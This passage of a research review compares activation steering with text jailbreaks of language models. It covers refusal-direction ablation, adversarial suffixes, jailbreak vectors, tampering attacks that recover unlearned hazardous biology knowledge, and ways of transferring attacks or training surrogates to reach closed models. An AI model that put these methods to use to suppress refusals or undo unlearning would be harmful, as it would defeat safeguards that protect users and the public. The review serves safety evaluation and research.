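Mishra and colleagues also compared attacks by outcome, which is closer to the practical problem. They put 572 harmful requests to seven models with no attack, with one simple text-side attack, and with steering that suppressed refusal. The table gives the percentage of requests that two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model appeared to answer. The second version was trained with latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely while its activations are being perturbed.

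| Model | No attack | Text-side attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |

In the second row, the text attack failed on all 572 requests while steering worked on most of them, so a model that is vulnerable to steering is not necessarily vulnerable to a given text attack. With 95 per cent confidence, the text attack's true success rate on similar requests is below about 0.5 per cent. This result supports the paper's warning more directly than the theorems do, because it compares the model's observed behaviour under both attacks.

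However, this counterexample involves only one simple text attack, and a stronger or more adaptable one might have succeeded. On the other six models, which had no latent adversarial training, the text attack succeeded 77 to 99.7 per cent of the time and steering at least 98 per cent. Seven models, several of them related, are too few to estimate how often success with steering predicts success with text, but the results do not suggest that the two weaknesses are independent.

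The rates also depend on a phrase-list judge, which can count harmless replies as successes. It gave the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model a success rate of 55.9 per cent with no attack, which may reflect weak safety training, refusals in unusual wording, or both. Such errors can't easily explain the difference between 0 and 91 per cent in the second row, but the exact figures may be inaccurate.

### How prompts move activations

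Later work has compared what prompts and steering do inside a model. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave six open models the same texts or images under different instructions, such as naming a story's topic or its emotion. They looked for the simplest mathematical operation that turns the activations under one instruction into those under another.

Adding one fixed vector to the activations, as ordinary steering does, or rotating and rescaling the whole set of them explained much of the change between the two instructions. Applying these operations inside the model also moved its answers towards those it gave under the second instruction. But they did not reproduce how the second instruction organized the activations. That required an affine map, which can also mix the numbers in an activation with each other. So prompting has something in common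 with steering, but it isn't equivalent to adding one vector. The tasks were harmless, and refusal might work differently.

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove a closer connection between prompting and steering inside a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention step. A head scores the available tokens and takes a weighted average of what they contribute. Adding a token to the prompt changes that average, and changing the activation of an existing token can have exactly the same effect on the head's output. The main condition is that some change to the existing token's activation alters how much attention it receives without altering what it contributes.

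The match is exact when the attending token's state belongs to a certain family. Outside that family, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. This result bounds how far apart the two outputs are, while the non-surjectivity theorems establish only that they differ.

It does not contradict those theorems. Zhu and Zhu hold the surrounding activations fixed, cover a single layer, and leave open whether the equivalence holds across a whole model. They also start from a prompt token and construct the steering change that matches it. Finding a token to match a given steering change is harder, because the vocabulary is fixed and may not contain one.

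### Steering and examples as shifts in one belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) disagree more fundamentally with a strict separation between steering and prompting. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, they describe both as ways to change how strongly a model "believes" that a concept applies, such as a persona it should adopt. In their account, steering shifts the model's starting belief, and examples in the prompt add evidence.

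They express belief as odds, the probability that the concept applies divided by the probability that it doesn't. In logarithms, the two influences simply add:

log odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the model's starting belief, m is the strength of steering, and N is the number of examples. The researchers fit a, b, γ and α to the model's behaviour. The exponent 1 − α allows each further example to count for less than the one before. When the log odds pass zero, the concept becomes more likely than not, so the number of examples needed to reach that point is

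N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the invented values b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model needs 36 examples without steering, 16 with m = 1, 4 with m = 2 and none with m = 3. Steering and text are therefore interchangeable in this mathematical model, at a rate one can calculate.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, mainly an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They gave the model up to 128 examples of answers that matched a persona and asked whether it would make certain statements. Three of the five main personas were harmful, such as psychopathy. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which behaviour switched.

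This is good evidence that the two influences combine in a regular way in these tests, but weaker evidence that they work through one internal mechanism. The curves are smooth and the formula has four adjustable numbers, so a close fit is less surprising than the correlations suggest. The formula also describes average behaviour better than individual responses, and it fails when steering is very strong. The researchers tested only one way of making steering vectors and only pairs of opposing concepts. In one additional model, steering had no clear effect.

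Mishra and colleagues call the belief account a useful abstraction, but argue that it does not hold for internal states. The two sets of findings are compatible because Bigelow and colleagues predict the probability of an answer, and two different internal states can give the same probability. For a closed service, the probability that users obtain a harmful answer matters more than the internal state that produces it, so the belief account is more relevant in practice, even though it rests on a fitted model instead of a proof.

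Even if the account is correct, text may not always be able to replace steering. The tests used yes-or-no questions about personas, not refusals of detailed harmful requests, and safety training might change how much a model learns from examples. In the invented case above, reducing γ from 1 to 0.01 would raise the number of examples needed from 36 to 360,000, far more than most models' context windows can hold, but the steering strength needed without examples would still be 3. Such a model would resist examples but remain easy to steer, much as the Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training resisted one text attack but not steering.

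## Measurements linking internal weaknesses to prompt weaknesses

Proofs do not settle whether prompts can do in practice what steering does, so researchers have tried to measure it. Some record what happens inside a model during a successful jailbreak prompt to see whether the prompt weakens refusal in the same way as steering. Others attack many models both internally and through prompts, then check whether the success of the internal attacks predicts the success of the prompts.

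### What a successful prompt does inside a model

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, usually meaningless to a reader, that stops a model from refusing when added to the end of a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues tested one on a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 128 harmful requests in three versions: alone, with the suffix, and with random text of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token and the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the requests alone and with random text, but with the suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

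The researchers traced much of this fall to the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads normally draw on the tokens of the request. When the suffix was added, they drew on it instead and contributed much less to the refusal direction. The effect resembles directional ablation, except that ablation removes the signal after the heads have written it, while the suffix prevents them from writing most of it.

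This analysis covers one suffix on one small model, and the researchers did not test whether restoring the signal would bring back refusal. Their ablation results make the suppression a plausible explanation for the suffix's success, but they note that Zou and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial suffixes did not significantly change a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings could be right if harmfulness and refusal lie along different directions, as Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest.

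Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied a much wider range of prompts. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and used seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each type j that worked on a model, they computed a "jailbreak vector":

v_j = mean of (activation with jailbreak j − activation without it)

A jailbreak vector is the average shift in a model's activations that a type of jailbreak causes at the end of a request. In the four models with weaker safety training, the vectors for different types of jailbreak pointed in broadly similar directions, with mean cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. Transformer activations can cluster for unrelated reasons, so the researchers compared these vectors with two controls. One came from translating the requests into Italian, which did not get past refusal, and the other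 represented happiness. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors.

The researchers then took prompts that had worked and subtracted a jailbreak vector while the model ran. In the same four models, each vector cut the average success rate from 100 per cent to 14 per cent or less, even though most of the prompts were other types of jailbreak. A random vector of the same length reduced it to 57 to 71 per cent. Results were similar in three Llama models with stronger safety training, but these tests used only 37 to 50 prompts per model.

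In an earlier version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) also added the vectors to plain harmful requests. Depending on the vector and the model, 27 to 93 per cent of these attacks succeeded, compared with 0 to 19 per cent for random vectors. This is evidence that steering can reproduce much of what a prompt does, but not that prompts can reproduce the effects of steering.

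The jailbreak vectors may work partly by suppressing a signal for harm. In six of the seven models, removing the harmfulness direction from the vectors made subtracting them much less effective at stopping jailbreaks. The jailbreak success rate was 0 to 14 per cent after subtracting the full vectors and 30 to 58 per cent after subtracting the reduced ones. In the seventh model, it rose only from 5 to 7 per cent. The reduced vectors still generally stopped more jailbreaks than random ones, so Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing harmfulness is a central part of what the jailbreaks have in common, but not all of it.

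Jailbreaks that suppressed this signal more did not reliably succeed more often. The two types that suppressed it most did not have the highest success rates, and another type that had relatively little effect on it in a Qwen model succeeded about 96 per cent of the time. Forecasting whether a new prompt will work would also require knowing how often prompts suppress the signal and still fail, but the analysis concentrates on successful prompts.

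### How the format of a question affects refusal

Ordinary prompts can also weaken the refusal signal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter models, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked the same questions with and without the answer options. The models refused some of the open-ended questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, which required a single-letter reply.

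When the Llama model was given open-ended questions that it usually refused, its activations had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. When the same questions were multiple-choice, the similarity was about 0.04, close to the 0.03 the researchers measured for harmless questions. The refusal signal itself didn't necessarily shrink, because cosine similarity also falls when the rest of the activation grows. For example, if the part along the refusal direction stays at 3 while everything else grows from 4 to 10, the cosine falls from 0.6 to 0.29.

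Epifantsev and colleagues also disabled the attention heads that contribute most to choosing an answer letter. In the Llama model, this raised the probability of starting with a typical refusal word from under 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. The increase suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but it was small and did not appear in the Qwen model.

This finding matters because the largest comparison of internal and prompt attacks scores most of its models on multiple-choice questions from the same test. Those scores are better evidence of what a model knows than of whether it would refuse.

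### Eleven attacks on 74 models

Steering removes refusal from nearly every open model that researchers have tried, including the one in Mishra and colleagues' study that resisted a text attack. Successful steering alone is therefore a weak predictor of which models are vulnerable to text attacks.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared a larger set of attacks on models with a wider range of defences. Their main experiment used 65 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology, saved eight snapshots during each training run, and added one model published by other researchers. A second experiment used nine existing versions of the same Llama model, eight trained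 to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them.

The researchers ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on these models. The prompt attacks included automated searches for effective text and one prompt written by a person. The tampering attacks were:

- perturbing the token vectors before they enter the first layer (embedding perturbation)
- perturbing the activations at a later layer (latent perturbation)
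- pruning, which deletes the weights that matter least
- fine-tuning on ordinary text unrelated to the hazardous topic (benign fine-tuning)
- two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning, which use data related to what the defence was meant to suppress

Latent perturbation is the closest of these to activation steering, but the researchers found each perturbation by optimization, whereas most of the steering experiments above averaged activations. None of the 11 attacks was directional ablation, so the study is only indirect evidence about the refusal-direction attack.

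An attack on an unlearned model succeeded if it raised the model's score on the WMDP biology questions. The original model scored 0.70, and guessing would score 0.25. The table shows the snapshot of each unlearning method that best combined unlearning with general ability. The last two columns give the share of the lost score that the strongest attack of each kind recovered.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered by prompt | Recovered by tampering |
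|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 4% | 93% |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 18% | 70% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 18% | 84% |
| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 2% | 88% |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 30% | 102% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 5% | 91% |
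| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% | 19% |
| PullBack and proJect | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 3% | 85% |

Representation rerouting had the best overall unlearning score. It trains a model to send its activations on the unwanted topic in unrelated directions. This cut the biology score from 0.70 to 0.26, a loss of 0.44. The shares recovered were therefore

prompt: (0.28 − 0.26) / 0.44 ≈ 5 per cent
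tampering: (0.66 − 0.26) / 0.44 ≈ 91 per cent

An evaluator who ran only the five prompt attacks would have found that the model still did little better than guessing, although most of the knowledge could be recovered.

Only the method called tamper attack resistance held up well against tampering, but the resulting model could barely write fluent text. It scored 0.12 on a conversation test where the original model scored 0.78.

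### Whether tampering forecasts prompt attacks

Che and colleagues put the results in a table with a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each of the 11 attacks. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that reproduce most of the variation in a table. Three patterns explained 89 per cent of the variation, which the researchers take as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

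Some of this overlap comes from including several attacks of the same kind. The success rates of the prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so their five columns contain little more information than one. Tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations with one another and with the prompt attacks. The strongest of the three patterns also separates the two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning from everything else, which suggests that fine-tuning works differently from prompting, even though both can recover the same knowledge.

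The paper claims that the success of tampering attacks can predict the success of prompt attacks and can also give a conservative estimate of it. These claims rest on different attacks. Even a weak attack can be a good predictor if it succeeds more often on models where prompts also succeed more often. A conservative estimate requires an attack at least as strong as the prompts, though it can be equally strong on every model.

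To test whether tampering attacks predict vulnerability to prompt attacks, the researchers compared each tampering attack with the best prompt attack on each model. According to a second-hand summary on the website OwnYourAI, the correlations were 0.58 for embedding perturbation, 0.66 for latent perturbation and 0.87 for pruning. A straight-line fit would therefore explain about 34, 44 and 76 per cent of the variation. Pruning was the best predictor of the three, but the same summary reports that it outperformed only 20 per cent of the prompt attacks, compared with 72 per cent for latent perturbation.

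The conservative estimate comes from adversarial fine-tuning. The better of its two forms did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. This result does not carry over to steering, so if a steering attack fails on a model, the study gives little reason to assume that prompt attacks will fail too.

The way the researchers built the set of models may also inflate the correlations. An early snapshot might still score 0.65, which leaves little for any attack to recover, while a late one that scores 0.26 leaves much more. Every attack would then tend to look weaker on early snapshots than on late ones, even if the attacks had nothing else in common. Che and colleagues reduce this problem, but don't eliminate it, by giving more weight to models with better unlearning scores. They also warn that the 65 results are not independent.

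Some of their other tests are harder to explain this way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supplied a prompt attack that only the co-authors affiliated with the institute knew about. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, but pruning and benign fine-tuning still predicted the attack's success. The researchers did not single out latent perturbation as still predictive.

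They also tested whether tampering results add anything for an evaluator who already has results from prompt attacks. Allowing tampering attacks among the four predictors improved the fit for worst-case prompt success from 0.77 to 0.83. Part of this gain could come from the selection procedure, because the researchers reported the best combination of attacks, and a search that includes tampering has more combinations to choose from. Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of the average success of prompt attacks.

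### The results for refusal

The nine ready-made Llama models are more relevant to steering jailbreaks, because the test measured whether they complied with harmful requests. On the eight models trained to refuse, fine-tuning again did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. It did worse than the best prompt attack on the ninth model, which was trained to comply, so a jailbreak could do little to increase its compliance.

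Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and the five prompt attacks in this group, but nine models are too few to rule one out. If the true correlation were 0.5, a test on nine models would detect it at the usual 5 per cent significance level only about a quarter of the time. The researchers also report that three patterns explain 96 per cent of the variation, which is less striking than it looks because nine models can produce at most eight patterns.

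They then compared tampering with Cascade, a proprietary attack by Haize Labs that spreads its prompts over several conversation turns. Tampering's success rate correlated with Cascade's but did not generally exceed it. This is a serious problem for the conservative estimate, since a developer could find that a model resists fine-tuning moderately well and still underestimate how well a good multi-turn attack would work. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the tampered models had only one turn, and fine-tuning combined with a multi-turn attack might have done better.

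### Stress test or false alarm

Che and colleagues justify tampering tests for closed models by analogy with engineering. Engineers design buildings to withstand loads several times greater than they expect, because they can't foresee every load. Similarly, an evaluator can't try every prompt, so the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on what prompts can elicit. Testing with stronger attacks on the model's internals might provide a safety margin.

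Casper (2025) goes further in the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, arguing that resistance to brief fine-tuning "can be the basis of a safety case for closed-weight models". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. He reasons that fine-tuning brings out hidden capabilities at least as well as any other known method, so a model that withstands it should also withstand prompts.

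The argument is strongest when a model withstands fine-tuning. If fine-tuning is at least as powerful as any prompt, failure to recover a capability by fine-tuning is good evidence that users can't recover it with text. The Cascade result weakens that premise for refusal, and the five models where the institute's attack beat fine-tuning weaken it slightly for unlearning. But withstanding fine-tuning would still be more reassuring than withstanding prompts alone.

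A model's failure is much harder to interpret. Suppose an evaluator raises an alarm whenever tampering recovers at least half of the lost score. This would flag seven of the eight models in the table above. The best prompt attack recovered no more than 30 per cent in any of them, so all seven alarms would be false, judged by these prompt attacks. The size of the tampering result would not help much either. Tampering recovered more from representation rerouting than from random misdirection (91 against 70 per cent), but prompts recovered less (5 against 18 per cent).

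Fine-tuning could also raise a model's score by teaching it the missing material rather than revealing that the material was still there. The evidence is mostly against this explanation. Che and colleagues found that a very small amount of training on biology papers without the hazardous material raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. So little training on other material could hardly have taught the models a whole field. The knowledge was probably still in the weights, although this doesn't establish that a prompt could elicit it.

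Nobody can confirm that the stress test's alarms are false, because five attacks are a tiny sample of possible prompts and attackers keep inventing new ones. This is a good reason not to dismiss the alarms, but it also makes them hard to test. If an alarm counts as correct whether or not anyone ever finds a working prompt, it doesn't help a developer choose between two models.

Whether a failed tampering test is a false alarm depends on how people can access the model. For an open-weight release, the risk is real because anyone can run the tampering attack itself. The same is true of a closed model if someone steals its weights, and partly true if customers can fine-tune it. For a text-only service, a failed test is a reason to search harder for prompts that get past the model's safeguards and to add safeguards outside the model, but it doesn't estimate how often users will succeed. A developer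 who treats it as an estimate could withhold a useful model, or work on tamper resistance when other work would do more good.

### From 8-billion-parameter models to frontier systems

Every model in Che and colleagues' study comes from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the researchers say other models may behave differently. The models share an architecture and nearly all of their training data, which makes their defences easier to compare. But frontier systems differ from one another in both architecture and training data, so a correlation found in this study may not hold among them.

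The kind of defence also matters, because most of the study's evidence concerns knowledge that a developer tried to remove, whereas a closed model that refuses a request may still know the answer. Even within the study, success in recovering WMDP answers only weakly predicted results on a separate biology test by the UK AI Security Institute, except for pruning and benign fine-tuning.

The developer of a closed model could test on its own models whether vulnerability to tampering predicts vulnerability to prompts. It would need several versions that differ in how well they resist attack, and it would have to record its predictions from the tampering results before testing new prompts. Che and colleagues' held-out attack shows how such a test could work. With a single frontier model, a developer can learn that tampering succeeds, but it cannot estimate a correlation.

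A working prompt may also exist without a user being able to find it. The two most effective prompt attacks on the unlearned models used a model's gradients to search for text. A user with only text access to a closed model would have to search by trial and error, or find the text on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one.

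## Experiments on transfer from one model to another

An attacker can try to transfer either a steering vector or a prompt from an open model to a closed one. A vector usually has little effect in an unrelated model unless someone first works out how the two models' internal states correspond, which requires access to both. Prompts transfer more easily, including to some closed models, but few of the prompts in these experiments came from steering.

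### How much of a vector survives a rotation

By the calculation of Gupta and colleagues mentioned earlier, only about 1.2 per cent of an internal attack's effect typically survives a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions. To derive this, they start with a network that turns an input x into a vector of H numbers, φ(x), and takes its dot product with a fixed vector w:

f(x) = w·φ(x)

The second network stores a rotated version of φ(x) and uses a rotated version of w, so its output matches the first network's for every input. An internal attack adds a vector δ to the stored representation. This changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), where the matrix Q is the rotation between the two networks' representations.

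For a δ of given length, the most damaging choice in the first network points along w. The share of the effect that carries over to the second is then

R = w·(Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. If the rotation is random, the copy is equally likely to point anywhere, so R behaves like one entry of a random vector of length one. The squares of the H entries add up to 1, which makes the average of R² equal to 1/H. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is close to √(2/(πH)). With 4,096 dimensions,

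√(2/(π × 4,096)) = √(2/12,868) ≈ 0.012

A vector that weakens refusal in one model is as likely to strengthen it slightly in the second model as to weaken it.

Large effects are extremely unlikely. Gupta and colleagues show that, in H dimensions, the chance of carrying over at least a share t of the effect is at most 2e^(−(H−1)t²/2). For a tenth of the effect in 4,096 dimensions, that is less than 3 in a billion. The chance of a large effect falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the typical effect shrinks much more slowly, halving when the number of dimensions quadruples. Their formulas therefore don't support their description of the harm itself as falling exponentially.

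### Tests of internal attacks

The researchers acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. They then searched for a single change that would make a classifier misclassify 20 images of one class as another.

Changes to the images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers not used in the search. Changes to the internal representation worked far less well on those classifiers, and searching against up to seven classifiers at once did not help. Attacks at the first layer sometimes transferred, possibly because the networks have diverged less at that layer. Sharing an architecture and training data is evidently not enough to make internal attacks transfer.

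Gupta and colleagues tested transfer between language models using soft prompts. A soft prompt replaces tokens with vectors that an optimizer can adjust freely, so it need not correspond to any text. They optimized soft prompts to make one model comply with harmful requests, then inserted them into other models whose vectors have the same length. They used eight models, mostly from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and repeated each attack five times. The soft prompts almost never worked on the other models.

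The optimization was unstable, and some soft prompts barely worked even on the model they were made for, which the researchers say limits their conclusions about language models. For the comparison with text attacks, they relied on an earlier study of different models instead of running text attacks on the same eight, so this experiment is less controlled than the one with image classifiers.

Soft prompts are only a proxy for steering vectors. They are extra positions added to the input before the first layer, whereas steering changes the activations of existing tokens, usually at a middle layer. Soft prompts are also optimized, and an optimizer can exploit peculiarities of one model. A refusal direction is an average over many requests, which should remove some of these peculiarities, so it might transfer better than a soft prompt.

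Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 related models. Many of the attacks worked as well on another of these models as on the original target. Activations on the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 for any two of these models, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

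This exception matters to companies that fine-tune an open model and offer the result as a closed service, and perhaps to developers whose open and closed models share a common origin. A vector found on the open model might work inside the closed one if someone stole the closed model's weights.

Two models can have a low cosine similarity and still organize information similarly. The researchers also used centered kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of similarities among texts within each model and ignores rotation. Some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99 out of 1, but others scored only about 0.4. Some unrelated models may therefore resemble the twins in holding similar information along different directions. The comparison used only 100 texts, so the scores are approximate.

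Tests on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, are closer to what users of a closed service can do. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) and Rando and colleagues (2024) each found that images designed to jailbreak one such model failed on others. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts more like an internal perturbation than like text, because in the models they studied, an encoder and an adapter convert each image into vectors for the language model to process.

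To test this, the researchers prepared text attacks on two of 16 models at a time and tried them on the other 14. A single attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across these models, with some sign of higher rates where the underlying language model was the same. Image attacks also transferred when the researchers optimized the adapter's output vectors instead of the image. This supports their explanation, because it bypasses the part that differs most between models. But a user can upload only an image, not the adapter's output. The researchers did not test models that process images and text in one network from the start, which they say is the usual design for the largest commercial models.

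### Learned maps between models

If two models differ mainly by a rotation, one can try to estimate the rotation and correct for it. In the twin example, someone who could read both models' activations on the same prompts would see that the original's third number always comes first in the twin, and the other two each move back one place. Reordering the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) in the same way gives (0, 0.6, 0.8), and ablating that direction in the twin removes its refusal signal completely.

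Real models differ in more complicated ways, so researchers estimate the correspondence from data. They typically run both models on the same texts and fit a matrix M and an offset b such that

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations. Adding a steering vector v to h_A changes the predicted h_B by Mv, because the offset is the same with and without steering. Mv is therefore the version of the vector to try in model B.

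Experiments on transferring steering between models began before the research on refusal directions. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) transferred a steering matrix from one GPT-2 model to models of 124 million to 6 billion parameters by mapping between their word vectors. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used a fitted map to transfer steering vectors from a small model to a larger one. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) also used a fitted map, to transfer vectors that change the language of a reply between two sizes of Gemma. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly had similar effects in the 8-billion-parameter version. The Gemma models shared a developer, as did the Llama models, which probably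 made transfer easier.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, which come from different developers. They fitted maps on neutral text and used them to transfer steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment from each model to the other two. The transferred vectors had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. To make the comparison fair, they set the strength of each vector so that all of them disturbed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. Another vector, which makes a model more likely to say it does not know an answer, kept 30 to 79 per cent of its effect.

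These shares are far above the 1.2 per cent in the rotation argument, but the results are compatible because that argument applies to a vector inserted unchanged, while a fitted map can correct for much of the difference between the models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) goes further, claiming that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. It tests this by transferring steering vectors for concepts that the researchers left out when fitting the rotation.

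The maps in Sadeghi and Becker's study explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variation in activations on neutral text, but only 13 to 47 per cent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Some of the lost steering effect may therefore come from poor maps rather than real differences between the models.

Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance performance, and did better than steering vectors in 11 of 12 comparisons. Two models may therefore be more alike in how a concept can be detected than in how it can be changed. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the receiving models' own probes had nearly perfect scores, which compresses differences, and nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by criteria set in advance.

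None of these vectors concerned refusals of harmful requests. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) transferred refusal suppression between all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their method converts one model's activations into the other's format, applies the steering there, and converts the resulting change back. It works best when each layer draws on a band of layers in the other model instead of a single counterpart. On three sets of harmful requests, it suppressed refusal more effectively than earlier kinds of map. The main results are averages over all pairs, so they could hide failures on some pairs.

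Korznikov and colleagues found that large random vectors can also weaken refusal, so an attack using a vector from another model can succeed even if the refusal direction did not transfer. Transfer experiments therefore need a random vector for comparison. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) includes one. It tested three pairs of models, mapping refusal directions both ways within each pair. Ablating a refusal direction mapped from the other model raised attack success much as ablating the model's own direction did, and consistently more than ablating a random direction.

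The comparison was hardest to interpret when the refusal direction was mapped from Mamba, which is not a transformer, to Mistral. The first control passed a random direction through the same map, and its results made the effect look as if it was not specific to the refusal direction. The gap became clear with an orthogonalized control, a random direction with the relevant overlap removed: attack success was 60 per cent with the mapped refusal direction and 27 per cent with the control.

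*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to transfer a refusal direction between models without directly matching their activations. It treats refusal as a mixture of simpler concepts that different models share. The method would compute a direction for each concept in the second model, then combine those directions in the proportions found in the first.

### What the maps require

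All of these methods need white-box access to the receiving model. Most of the maps come from activations in both models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry* instead uses the matrices that convert final activations into token scores, which are part of the weights. *Universal Refusal Circuits* requires new concept directions inside the receiving model. Inserting the finished vector also requires access to the model's internals. Sudakov and colleagues note that their method applies only to open models, or to a closed model if its provider runs it.

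An attacker with this much access would have little use for a map, because they could compute the model's own refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did. The maps are more useful as evidence about whether models share a weakness. If refusal directions correspond across models from several developers, a closed model with similar training may well have one too. But Sudakov and colleagues did not test this on a closed model, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters. Frontier developers may also train refusal differently.

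Gupta and colleagues raise the possibility that internal attacks will transfer better between larger models. They cite a hypothesis by Huh and colleagues (2024) that models converge on similar representations as they grow. However, the similarity measure Huh and colleagues developed ignores rotation. Two models could be nearly identical by that measure, and a vector from one could still fail in the other unless it was first mapped into the other's representation space.

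### Which prompts transfer between open models

Prompts can be used on any of these models without a map, because all of the models accept text. But a prompt that works on one model often fails on another, and it is hard to predict which prompts will transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for measurable factors that make transfer more likely.

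They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 adversarial inputs. Each model answered every input ten times, giving about 2 million replies. An automated judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much it helped with the harmful request.

The researchers define a prompt's strength as its average score over the ten replies, and its success as the highest of the ten scores. A prompt that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times has a strength of 0.09 but a success of 0.9. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both the lowest and highest possible values.

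To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues ran both on 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then checked how many of these neighbours the two models had in common. If m neighbours out of 100 are shared on average, the similarity is

m / (200 − m)

so 50 shared neighbours give a score of 0.33. Rotating a model's activations leaves the score unchanged, since it does not affect which prompts are close together.

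Across the 380 ordered pairs of models, the more alike two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had weak transfer by this measure, although some less similar pairs also had strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This measure of transfer is the probability that a prompt that succeeds on the second model was stronger on the first than a prompt that fails. It does not measure how often attacks succeed. It could be close to 1 even if only 1 per cent of prompts succeeded on the second model, as long as those were the strongest on the first.

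Similarities within model families may explain part of the pattern. In 114 of the 380 pairs, both models come from the same family. Such models often have similar safety training as well as similar representations, and either could help a prompt transfer. The relationship is tighter among larger models, but that finding is based on only six models, three of which are 70-billion-parameter Llamas, so it may not hold for much larger systems.

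### Making a surrogate more like its target

The researchers also tested whether making two models more alike would increase transfer. They trained a surrogate on the target's answers to benign requests, which made jailbreaks transfer better from the surrogate to the target in all three pairs, though the paper gives the size of that improvement only in charts. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the pair with the largest change, equivalent to going from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours out of 100. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs.

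This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed one of the models and observed the result, but it still does not isolate similarity as the cause. They measured transfer as average success on the target among prompts that were strong on the surrogate, and training the surrogate changes which prompts count as strong. If the surrogate became harder to jailbreak, only the best prompts would still qualify, and that could raise the average even if similarity had no effect.

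The finding is relevant to closed models because the surrogate learns only from text the target produces, so a developer cannot prevent this kind of imitation just by keeping its weights secret. But all three targets were open models, and the experiment does not show how much a surrogate would gain from a much larger closed model.

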